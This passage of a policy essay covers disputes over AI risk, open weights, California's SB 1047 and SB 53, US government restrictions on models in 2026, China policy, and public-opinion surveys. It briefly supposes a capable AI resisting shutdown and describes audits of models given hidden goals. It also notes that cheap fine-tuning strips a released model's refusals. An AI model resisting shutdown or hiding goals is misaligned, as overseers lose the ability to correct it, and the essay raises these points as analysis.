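Timelines can be tested only if forecasters name dates and someone checks them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* uses a survey meant partly to track the view that automating AI research will cause a surge in capabilities. The most useful evidence would be whether progress speeds up as AI does more of the research. If AI did nearly all of it for several years and progress remained steady, that would count against a sudden leap to superintelligence.

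Economic growth might also help settle the dispute, but people would interpret it differently. The concerned participants saw a 43 per cent chance that the economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year before 2070, while the sceptics saw a 2 per cent chance. One concerned participant would be less worried after such a year, because humanity would have survived the arrival of very powerful AI.

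Whether AI can be controlled is the hardest part of the dispute to settle. A capable system resisting shutdown in real use would be strong evidence of danger, but, as MIRI argues, good behaviour in weak systems proves little about stronger ones. Researchers could learn more from good results by giving a model a hidden goal and asking a separate team to find and remove it. If such teams repeatedly succeeded with increasingly capable models, that would be a reason for confidence.

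Sceptics and the concerned also differ in how much a disaster would change their estimates of the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to imagine that AIs had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The median sceptic would then put the risk of existential catastrophe at 1.3 per cent, and the median concerned participant at 17 per cent.

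## The dispute over who should control AI: open weights, regulation and China

Even if people can keep advanced AI under control, someone has to control it. A few companies could keep the best models on their own servers, a government could decide who may use them, or developers could release them to everyone. Alternatively, nobody could have them, which is what MIRI wants for superintelligence. Much of the disagreement about open weights, regulation and China depends on which of these arrangements people trust most or fear least.

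The disagreement is harder to see when opposing camps use the same slogan. In *AI Factions*, Gage points out that the investors at Andreessen Horowitz use "democratize AI" to mean open source and deregulation, while AI Populists use it to mean public ownership and access.

### Open weights

A developer that releases a model's weights can't recall them, and it also loses most of its safeguards. Someone with a copy can leave out the filters that check questions and answers, and nobody can ban them for misuse. They can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on examples of answers to dangerous requests. Fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of what the original training cost and can undo much of the model's tendency to refuse such requests.

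Supporters of openness also point to what people can do with a copy of a model. In an August letter to a California state senator, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that governments and the public can evaluate open models more transparently, and that such models increase competition and reduce bias. A researcher with the weights can study the model's internal workings without the company's permission. A business with its own copy can keep using it if the supplier raises prices, goes bankrupt or has to withdraw the product.

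The harm a release does depends on what attackers could do without it. Suppose 100 criminal groups could carry out an attack with a new open model, but 90 of them could already do it with models they can download. The release adds 10 potential attackers. If no comparable model were available, it would add 100. An accelerationist can therefore support a release without denying that criminals will use it.

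In late 2026 the best open models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. Amazon released the weights of a model called Ergo on 1 December as an American alternative, but The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on two coding tests. An American limit on models no better than Kimi would do little to stop attackers and would leave more of the world's developers relying on Chinese models. This does not weaken the argument for holding back a model far more capable than anything people can already download.

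CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in November of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. Keeping weights private therefore doesn't prevent misuse, though a company can cut off a stolen account once it finds it. The agency said the attacks were faster and cheaper but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. This fits Amodei's hope that defence can keep up in cybersecurity, but it isn't evidence about biology, where he is more pessimistic.

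Limits on open weights can be useful even if they only delay the spread of a capability. If open models are six months behind closed ones, defenders have six months to use the closed models to find and fix weaknesses before everyone has the same tools. The delay helps much less if software companies don't install the fixes, or if the danger is a pathogen whose vaccine would take years to develop.

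Safety advocates should worry less about open models if ones that could give real help with biological weapons circulated for several years without a serious attempt, or if researchers found safeguards that survived fine-tuning. Accelerationists should reconsider if investigators traced a major attack to a downloaded model and a closed service would probably have blocked it. The ethics camp has no settled position, but evidence about who benefits would help. The case for release would be stronger if hospitals and small-language communities ran open models on their own machines than if nearly all of them rented computing power from the largest technology companies.

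### Who supported SB 1047?

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener on the most powerful AI models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Many organisations put their positions on the bill in writing, and these show which alliances formed over specific legislation.

*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) reports that the bill would have covered models above $100 million in training costs and 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill was meant to prevent catastrophes, which *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) describes as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

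The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), they listed supporters including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, more than 120 employees of leading AI companies, several trade unions and the National Organization for Women. Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin had also praised the bill.

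Some of these supporters were more worried about corporate power than about extinction. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, told Lovely that the question was "Who decides?" and that the people now making the decisions could "fit in a minivan". Accountable Tech, which campaigned for the bill, said AI tools were already threatening democracy, civil rights and the environment. Their concern is close to the ethics camp's argument about power, and it led them to support a bill about catastrophes.

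In an appendix, Chun and colleagues list OpenAI as a supporter of Wiener's bill, but OpenAI's letter to him of 21 August is headed "OPPOSE". OpenAI (2024) argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security for federal agencies, and that a patchwork of state laws would weaken America's lead over countries such as China. It was willing to let states make rules on bias in hiring and on deepfakes, which are the ethics camp's subjects, but wanted to leave the safety camp's subjects to the federal government.

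Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener's reply that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing rules about weapons of mass destruction, but it didn't name any duty that developers shouldn't have.

Chun and colleagues also count Anthropic as a supporter, which is roughly right but too strong. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it wasn't certain. It liked that the bill required companies to publish safety plans and be honest about them, and that it tied a company's liability if something went wrong to the quality of its plan. It disliked the state's remaining powers to act before any harm had occurred. It also asked California to keep "a laser focus on catastrophic risks" and not use the law for unrelated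 goals.

Anthropic said that detailed rules were premature because nobody yet knew the best safety practices, but that they might make sense in as little as two to three years. Amodei called for compulsory testing 27 months later, in November 2026. His company had therefore partly predicted his change of position that year, though he attributed it to faster progress and the Hugging Face incident.

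### The case against the bill

The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes letters opposing the bill from Google, from Meta, and from the startup investor Y Combinator together with more than 130 startup founders. Google claimed the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. Researchers at several Californian universities also signed a statement opposing the bill, according to CalChamber (2024). Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress, argued that the bill might damage open source and open science, which had produced most of the discoveries behind modern AI.

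Andreessen Horowitz made the most detailed case against the bill. It said startups would need expensive outside lawyers, that existing laws already banned biological weapons and large cyberattacks, and that hackers could exploit a shutdown mechanism. It also expected the bill to soon cover many startups, because the computing power used to train models was growing 4.1-fold a year. It counted at least three existing models above a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

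That threshold applied to people who fine-tuned a model the bill already covered. The threshold for training a new model was 10²⁶, which no known model had passed, according to Lovely. But at the growth rate Andreessen Horowitz cited, training compute would grow from the first threshold to the second in about ten months, so the firm was right that the computing threshold wouldn't exclude many models for long. The $100 million threshold would have protected small companies better. Andreessen Horowitz replied that many AI startups had raised more than that from investors, but a startup can raise $100 million without spending it all on training one model.

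The firm had a stronger argument about open models. It read the bill as requiring developers to be able to shut down models that other people had already downloaded, which is impossible. Wiener said he had never intended this and had amended the bill to make that clear. Since only closed companies could carry out a *full shutdown* of every copy, a small difference in drafting could have decided whether the bill was a safety rule or a ban on releasing powerful models openly.

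OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which is a problem for Marc Andreessen's theory that large firms support safety rules to keep out competitors. *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, written from the safety side, invited critics to retract any claim that the bill would give OpenAI a permanent monopoly. The companies' opposition is good evidence that they didn't expect the bill to help them. They could still hope to shape a federal law in their favour, so the theory may hold elsewhere.

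The bill's opponents also included people with no stake in AI companies. In March 2024 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told a Senate committee that it would support the bill if legislators amended it (EFF, 2024). It liked the plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. But in its review of the year, EFF (2024) said it had opposed the bill because "speculative, long-term, catastrophic outcomes" draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing. It also distrusted letting companies certify their own safety.

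There is some evidence against the first objection. Newsom signed 17 other AI bills in the month before he vetoed SB 1047, according to Chun and colleagues, so a long fight over catastrophic risk didn't stop the legislature from dealing with other subjects. Nobody knows whether it would have passed more AI bills without SB 1047.

Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it judged models by their size and computing power rather than by whether people used them in risky settings or for critical decisions. Many ethics researchers would agree that rules should depend on how a model is used. Here the argument helped defeat a bill that accelerationists opposed because they wanted fewer rules altogether.

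### The laws that followed

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group on the most advanced models, and Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53. The state Senate passed it 37 to 0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), and it became law in 2025. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat (California Legislature, 2025). The law also protects employees who report dangers and revives the plan for CalCompute. New York followed with the RAISE Act.

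SB 53 requires AI companies to disclose information to the public but lets them make most decisions themselves. This makes it acceptable to people who distrust both companies and regulators, and it is an easy way to learn whether stricter rules are necessary. If companies report few serious incidents while models become much more powerful, and employees confirm that the companies aren't hiding any, a safety advocate should see less need for licensing. If employees keep revealing dangers that companies concealed, an accelerationist should have less confidence in leaving safety to developers. The predicted exodus from California can also be tested, although SB 53 is milder than the bill that prompted the prediction. An ethics researcher could look at whether laws like these help people harmed by ordinary uses of AI or cover only rare disasters.

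### When the government used its power

In June 2026 the American government blocked an AI model, after years of argument about whether it should be able to. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, the order stated that it created no compulsory licence. Just Security writes that the president couldn't lawfully have created one without authority from Congress, and that he didn't claim any in the order.

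Ten days later the government turned to export controls. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) reports that it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disputed the rationale but took both models offline (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026), so Americans lost access too.

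On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, but said this shouldn't become the long-term default (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). The same day, the government let some American companies use Mythos (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). It lifted the restrictions on both Anthropic models on 30 June, after a Commerce Department review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). The administration reportedly completed its "voluntary framework" in early August but didn't publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

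The episode strengthened both sides of the argument about open weights. The government could withdraw Fable 5 only because Anthropic had kept the weights, and the safety camp wants to preserve that ability. But customers who had built products on Fable 5 lost it through no fault of their own. Andreessen Horowitz had warned in 2024 that startups could suddenly lose access to a model if California's attorney general ordered a shutdown. Less than two years later, customers lost access under a president whom Andreessen had supported, and without a new law.

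People on all sides criticised the government, but for different reasons.

Safety advocates mostly objected to how the government had acted. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of a licensing system, because it was arbitrary and came after the model's release, but agrees with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe models. Amodei still wanted the government to have this power in November, after officials had used a form of it against Anthropic, because he thought it would be more dangerous if no one could intervene.

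Free-market critics objected to the power itself. Before the order, the James Madison Institute argued that a government able to block a company's revenue could demand concessions, including limits on speech, and compared this with the Chinese government's veto over AI products. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said that the order had produced an involuntary approval system, as the paper's author had predicted. The accelerationist movement had helped elect this administration, so these critics couldn't blame their usual opponents.

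The reactions closest to the ethics camp's concerns came from groups that work on civil liberties and accountable government. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban on foreign users "chaotic" and wondered whether it previewed future regulation. The ban excluded people, including employees, by nationality, which gives the ethics camp reason to want courts and published criteria as well as a regulator.

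Reviewing models before release could be worthwhile even if most of the models blocked are safe. Suppose officials correctly block 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly block 10 per cent of safe ones. If one model in 20 is dangerous, then for every 20 models they review, they will block on average 0.8 dangerous ones and 1.9 safe ones, so about 70 per cent of the models they block will be safe. But if releasing a dangerous model does 100 times as much harm as blocking a safe one, the review prevents more harm than it causes whenever more than about one model in 800 is dangerous.

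These figures are invented, and they assume that officials try to be accurate. An official who blocks models to punish a company's politics will make more mistakes, and companies may stop criticising the government to avoid being targeted. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the administration's approach as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. If the government doesn't publish its reasons, outsiders can't tell whether a decision was made out of caution or favouritism.

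Published decisions would therefore be the most useful evidence. A safety advocate should trust state control less if officials repeatedly blocked companies they disliked and approved riskier models from companies they favored. An accelerationist should trust it more if reviewers met their deadlines, explained their decisions and found serious dangers that developers had missed. Ethics researchers would want to know whether the people a model affects, as well as its developer, could read and challenge those explanations.

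### Opposite ways to beat China

As with chip sales, people on both sides of other issues argue that their policy would help beat China. The table gives each side's argument.

| Policy | Why it would help beat China | Why it would do the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict chip sales | Advanced chips are what Chinese companies most lack | Chinese companies will build their own instead of depending on American ones |
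| Regulate American developers | People adopt technology faster when they trust it | Rules slow American companies down |
| Restrict foreign access to American models | Rivals can't use the strongest systems | Foreign customers will turn to Chinese models |
| Release American open weights | Developers around the world will build on them | Chinese companies can use and copy them |

Justen suggests asking which policy a person is trying to promote when they mention China. In the letters about SB 1047, for example, OpenAI cited China as a reason for federal rules instead of state ones. Andreessen Horowitz said it was the worst time for new burdens because Chinese companies were catching up, and listed China among the places where California's developers might go.

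The best policy on chips depends on timelines. Suppose, for example, that China can make 30 units of computing power a year. If America refuses to sell it chips, Chinese manufacturers win all the domestic customers and increase output by 60 per cent a year. If America sells it 50 units a year, their output grows by only 30 per cent a year.

| China's annual supply | No American sales | American sales |
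|---|---|---|
| Now | 30 | 80 |
| After one year | 48 | 89 |
| After two years | 77 | 101 |
| After three years | 123 | 116 |

In this invented example, refusing to sell leaves China with less computing power for two years and more from the third. Someone who expects the decisive period for AI to come within two years should therefore prefer controls, while someone who expects it in ten might prefer sales. If Chinese manufacturers would grow as fast either way, perhaps because their government subsidises them, sales would only add to China's supply. Economists could estimate how much American sales affect that growth rate, so this is one of the easier parts of the dispute to settle.

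In June 2026, Washington cut foreign customers off from an American model overnight, which complicates the case for sales. Supporters of sales want other countries to depend on American technology, but foreign customers are less likely to accept that dependence after the cutoff. RANE argues that restricting access to American models could help Chinese companies sell theirs abroad.

The SB 1047 letters support the ethics camp's view that companies use the race with China as an excuse for weak rules. However, Chinese companies were catching up, even if Andreessen Horowitz stood to gain by saying so. The ethics camp's better argument is to question what winning the race would achieve for ordinary people, since someone wrongly refused a job by an algorithm is no better off if the algorithm is American.

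Talks between the United States and China are an early test of whether the two governments can compete over AI and still agree to restrain it. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said AI should remain "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

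These results are modest, because a promise about military decisions doesn't limit how powerful either country's models become, and neither government can check an unwritten promise. Still, the talks count against the claim that China will never discuss limits, which some accelerationists use to dismiss a slowdown. The talks don't yet show that the worldwide ban MIRI proposes is achievable.

An agreement that let each side inspect the other's largest data centres would provide much stronger evidence. If inspectors could verify that China was slowing down, an accelerationist who wants speed only because of China would lose that reason. If China signed and then secretly trained larger models, safety advocates who rely on a treaty would have to reconsider. Supporters of chip controls should change their minds if Chinese companies caught up without American chips. Supporters of selling chips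 to China should change theirs if Chinese companies bought American chips but developed their own replacements just as quickly. For the ethics camp, the most relevant evidence would come from countries that choose between American and Chinese systems. If people there had more privacy and better ways to challenge decisions under one country's systems than under the other's, the winner of the race would matter to them.

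## How public opinion on AI is organised

A person who fits none of the camps may still have well-organised opinions about AI. For example, someone who expects every new technology to do harm might fear job losses, deepfakes and extinction, and want strict rules to prevent all three. These opinions would be closely connected but would not match any camp's package. So if most people fall outside the camps, public opinion on AI could have very little structure, or could be organised differently from the camps.

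### Choosing between regulations

Lundgren and Tallberg used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between imaginary options with varying features. In December 2025, respondents in seven countries each saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, with three pairs each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to protect people from harm or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. Because these features were combined at random, researchers can tell how much each one affects people's choices.

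People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56 per cent of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44 per cent, a gap of 12 percentage points. This slightly understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 per cent of pairs. A rough calculation suggests that people chose safety about 60 per cent of the time when the aims differed. The preference for safety was about four times as strong as either the preference for government over company rules or the preference for international over national ones. It appeared in all three areas and all seven countries, though in China it was too small to be statistically clear.

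Lundgren and Tallberg placed respondents on the left or right by asking about income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government. The two sides made similar choices, and differed only slightly even on whether governments or companies should write the rules, where the researchers had predicted a gap. Perceived risk mattered much more than political position. People preferred safety more strongly if they saw AI as a risk rather than an opportunity, found its consequences unpredictable or expected it to harm them personally.

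One opinion about AI does help to predict another, but this particular link is unsurprising. The main results are also averages, which don't show whether people who hold one opinion also tend to hold another. If 60 per cent of people want safety first and 53 per cent want governments to write the rules, these could be mostly the same people, or the two preferences could be unrelated. Each respondent made nine choices, so researchers could use the same data to find out.

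The study compared a social elite of 1,632 well-educated, well-paid professionals and managers with 6,446 people who were none of these things. Both groups leaned towards safety, but the elite's preference was 8.5 points smaller, a large difference given that the overall preference was 12 points. Nationality may explain part of it. About 48 per cent of the Indian sample and 35 per cent of the Chinese sample counted as high-income, compared with about 13 per cent of the American, British and German ones, so the elite probably includes many people from India and China, where the preference for safety was weakest. The elite's views also can't be taken as those of the camps, since most of its members have no part in the AI debate.

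### Four levels of concern

In August 2024, Pew Research Center asked Americans how concerned they were about six AI problems: biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, weaker human connection and job losses. It also asked whether they were more excited or concerned about AI, whether they trusted it with important decisions, and whether regulation had gone far enough. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) applied latent class analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers, to 5,255 of the responses and settled on four groups.

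| Group | Share of adults | Typical answer on the six problems | Think regulation hasn't gone far enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Mixed, with about half "not at all" or "not too" concerned | Evenly divided |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat" concerned | 44% |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very" concerned | 65% |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "Extremely" concerned | 67% |

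Rafe and colleagues conclude that these groups differ in kind, not just in their level of concern, but most of the table looks like a scale from low to high concern. None of the groups worries about bias while dismissing job losses, or the other way round. The statistical fit also kept improving up to seven groups, the most they tried, which is what we would expect if the method were dividing a continuous range of concern into smaller and smaller parts. The one clear exception is that Moderate Skeptics thought worse of AI's driving than people in Extreme Alarm did, so trust in AI doesn't simply fall as concern rises.

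Age, sex, education, income, race, region and politics together barely predicted which group a person belonged to.

Concern was also only weakly associated with opinions about regulation. Rafe and colleagues measured each link with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. It ranged from 0.33 to 0.45 between pairs of concerns, but only from 0.09 to 0.17 between a concern and the regulation question. As the table shows, "extremely" concerned people were hardly more likely than "very" concerned ones to want more regulation.

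The question format may exaggerate this contrast. All six questions about problems had the same five answers, so someone who tends to choose strong answers could tick "extremely" every time. The regulation question had only three answers, none of them about strength of feeling.

In Germany, fear of AI predicted opinions about regulation somewhat better. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) used June 2023 telephone interviews with 1,506 people to build a Bayesian network, a map of which answers still help to predict each other once the other answers are known. In their map, fear that AI will become uncontrollable leads to opinions about the European Union's planned AI rules, which lead to support for legal requirements. Among people who strongly agreed that they feared losing control, 48 per cent thought the EU's rules weren't strict enough, compared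 with 17 per cent of those who strongly disagreed.

The paper's own probabilities imply that fear of losing control accounts for at most about 10 per cent of the differences between people's opinions about the EU's rules. The paper attributes 87.7 per cent of the variance in these opinions to that fear, which would mean the two were extraordinarily closely linked, but this figure can't describe the differences between people's answers.

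Support for legal requirements was even harder to predict, because 90 per cent of respondents wanted them, including 94 per cent of left-wing voters and 88 per cent of right-wing voters.

### Are present and future dangers feared together?

These results suggest that members of the public may differ mainly in how much they worry about AI in general. If so, someone who worries a lot will fear both extinction and discrimination, although the safety and ethics camps treat them as rival priorities. The ratings below are invented to illustrate this difference.

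| Worry out of 10 | Extinction | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Safety advocate | 9 | 5 |
| Accelerationist | 1 | 2 |
| Ethics researcher | 2 | 9 |
| Unworried voter | 2 | 3 |
| Average voter | 5 | 6 |
| Very worried voter | 8 | 9 |

The correlation between the two worries is almost zero (0.03) among the three camp members and perfect among the three voters. If the hypothesis is right, the public could be more constrained than the camps on this pair of questions. This would resemble Converse's exception, in which voters answered several questions according to their feelings about one social group.

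*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) provides some of the most direct evidence, from a survey of 1,800 Americans. The questions were whether AI would cause widespread unemployment, whether people risked losing control over their lives, whether military AI could escalate conflicts, and whether unchecked development could threaten humanity's existence. The answers had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.82, a measure of how closely answers to a set of questions are related. With four questions, that means an average correlation of about 0.53 between pairs of answers.

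People who feared for humanity's existence therefore tended to fear more ordinary harms too. But a high alpha doesn't prove that a single general worry explains the pattern. Suppose the questions formed two pairs, with correlations of 0.8 within each pair and 0.4 between them. The average correlation would still be 0.53 and alpha would still be 0.82, even though people were distinguishing between two kinds of danger.

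The German survey supports the same conclusion. Of those who strongly agreed that AI would spread more false information, 56 per cent strongly feared that it would become uncontrollable, compared with 19 per cent of those who strongly disagreed. Reconstructing the full table from the published probabilities gives a gamma of roughly 0.4. This is higher than any of Converse's averages for voters in 1958, though both German questions are about the same technology.

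Some of this worry may reflect a general tendency to worry, or to choose stronger survey answers, rather than concern about AI in particular. Rafe and colleagues found that the two most concerned groups also saw speeding, drunk driving and phone use at the wheel as worse problems in their communities than the other two groups did.

The hypothesis also doesn't account for the benefits people expect from AI. In an early 2026 survey, reported in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, only 17 per cent of Americans expected AI to be good for the country over the next decade, but 57 per cent expected it to be good for medical research. In *Whose AI?*, Bao, Krause and colleagues grouped 2,700 Americans by the benefits they saw in AI as well as the risks. According to Rafe and colleagues, the study used 2020 data and found five groups. A third of people were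 negative, but 28.5 per cent were "ambivalent" and 24 per cent "tepid". If a survey covers only dangers, researchers can't distinguish people who see great risks and great benefits from those who see only the risks.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are consistent with the hypothesis, since headlines about extinction didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. However, none of the surveys tests it on the camps' central dispute. The Pew questions cover bias but not extinction, while *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* covers existential threats but not bias. The evidence suggests that people have a general worry about AI that includes both distant and ordinary dangers, but it is only a reasonable guess that this worry includes both extinction and discrimination.

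### Where party matters

Democrats and Republicans in the United States disagree more about regulating AI than about whether it will do harm. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, most of whom took part in both. The results here are from June and July.

| Share who agree | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
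| AI's overall impact on the country will be negative | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Its impact on jobs will be negative | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| Its impact on the environment will be negative | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| They oppose new data centres in their area | 69% | 54% | 15 |

In February and March the gap was 7 points on AI's overall impact and 24 on regulation, so the pattern is fairly stable. Majorities in both parties think the government has done too little.

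The 22-point gap doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that left and right made similar choices in the conjoint experiment, because the questions were different. Asking Americans in 2026 whether "the government" has done enough is partly asking them to judge Donald Trump, and a Republican who wants strict AI rules may still not want to criticise the president. Lundgren and Tallberg described imaginary proposals without indicating who was in power, and they classified people by their economic views, which don't always match their party.

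Naming politicians makes the partisan difference much larger. In the early 2026 survey, 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans said Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. This 65-point gap is very large, but it was the smallest among the eight issues the Annenberg Public Policy Center tested, with gaps of 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. Many people without detailed views on AI can answer the AI question because they know which politician they prefer.

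In the same survey, 83 per cent of people who expected AI's impact to be very negative said the government had done too little, compared with 43 per cent of those who expected it to be very positive. A large minority of the greatest optimists therefore wanted more regulation, a combination that is uncommon among accelerationists.

Partisan divisions are clearer in beliefs about AI's economic effects. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians who would win and lose from AI, and found that their beliefs already matched partisan divisions. Magistro (2026), in *Mapping the Mindsets*, names four types of belief. Complementers think AI will help workers do their jobs, Substituters think it will replace them, Skeptics doubt it will have the promised effects, and Uncertains don't know what to expect.

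Substituters were more likely to support heavy regulation of AI, taxes on automation and restrictions on immigration. In American politics, automation taxes usually appeal to the left and immigration restrictions to the right, but both make sense to someone who wants to protect workers from competition from machines or other people. This combination matches neither a party's programme nor the positions of any of the three camps. People with more optimistic beliefs preferred to help workers adapt through education and retraining, as Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*.

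Other evidence also suggests that jobs are an unusually partisan part of the issue. *The Politics of AI* reports that 30.1 per cent of Democrats and 25 per cent of Republicans used AI frequently in early 2026, a gap it explains by differences in education. The exception was the partisan gap in how likely people thought AI was to take their jobs, which education didn't explain. In Annenberg's survey, half of employed Democrats feared losing their job or some of their hours because of AI, compared with 32 per cent of employed Republicans.

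Borwein and colleagues' findings are consistent with the small party gap on AI's overall impact, because a Democrat worried about jobs and a Republican worried about children may both call that impact negative. The study's interviews took place in November 2023, before the preemption fights of 2025, so it can't show whether AI has become more partisan since. Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes a follow-up by Magistro that will survey 2,000 people in each of four waves over 18 months.

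Local officials are a useful middle case between camp members and the public. Hatz and colleagues found that most of the American local officials they surveyed in 2022 and 2023 supported government oversight of AI. Democrats supported it more strongly and consistently, but Republicans moved towards majority support between the two years, as ChatGPT made the technology famous. Such a quick change suggests that party loyalty did not firmly determine their views on AI.

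### Why the correlations can mislead

Survey correlations can be too low because people don't always give the same answer to the same question. Someone who hesitates between "somewhat" and "very" may choose one in March and the other in July without having changed their mind. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for views on local data centres. It was only 0.66 even for how often they had used AI in the past month.

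Such errors weaken every correlation between opinions. If a typical question has a reliability of 0.6, meaning that two measurements of an unchanged opinion would correlate at 0.6, and two opinions have a true correlation of 0.5, a survey will find

0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.30

If AI professionals answer more carefully, with a reliability of 0.9, the same true correlation will appear as 0.45. They will look more constrained than the public even though their opinions are no more closely connected. This is a serious objection to any comparison of elites and voters based on single questions, including Converse's.

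Annenberg's figures probably understate how reliable people's answers are, because some people changed their minds between the two surveys. Opposition to local data centres, for example, rose from 49 to 61 per cent. Researchers can also make their measures more reliable by averaging answers to several questions on the same subject. The average of four questions that each have a reliability of 0.6 has a reliability of about 0.86.

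The wording of questions can have the opposite effect. Some people tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them. Imagine 100 people with two unrelated opinions, 25 in each of the four possible combinations, so that gamma is 0. Replace five people from each combination with 20 who agree with every statement. The table then has 40 people who agree with both statements and 20 in each of the other three combinations, and gamma becomes

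(40 × 20 − 20 × 20) / (40 × 20 + 20 × 20) = 0.33

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* used four statements, and agreeing with any of them counted as seeing a risk. People who tend to agree with whatever statement they are given would therefore appear worried about all four risks.

The German survey also included positive statements, which helps check whether people were simply agreeing with everything. Among people who strongly agreed that AI would make everyday life easier, 23 per cent strongly feared that it would become uncontrollable, compared with 64 per cent of those who strongly disagreed. If people were simply agreeing with everything, the pattern would have been the reverse. A habit of agreeing may still have inflated the link between fears of losing control and fears of false information, but it can't explain the whole pattern of German answers.

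A third difficulty is that many people have no settled opinion. In the early 2026 survey, 33 per cent of Americans weren't sure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI, a question close to the dispute over preemption. Thirty per cent weren't sure how AI would affect competition with China. Another 43 per cent expected a negative impact, but it's unclear whether they meant that America would fall behind or that the rivalry would get worse.

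If researchers leave out people who are unsure, the remaining opinions will probably look more constrained than those of the public as a whole. If they push everyone to answer, some people will guess, which lowers the correlations. Others may answer from their general feeling about AI. A person who has never thought about extinction but dislikes chatbots may agree that AI threatens humanity, and then agree that it threatens jobs for the same reason. Some of what looks like general worry could therefore come from how people answer unfamiliar questions, and their answers might become less correlated as they learned more about each danger.

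Inattention also adds noise. In the conjoint experiment, about 39 per cent of respondents failed a demanding attention check, which required them to select only "Radio" and "TikTok" from a list of news sources. People also chose the first proposal about 56 per cent of the time. The order was random, so this didn't bias the averages, and preferences were slightly stronger among people who passed the check. But careless answers would be a bigger problem for a study of how each person's choices fit together than for a study of averages.

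### The missing comparison

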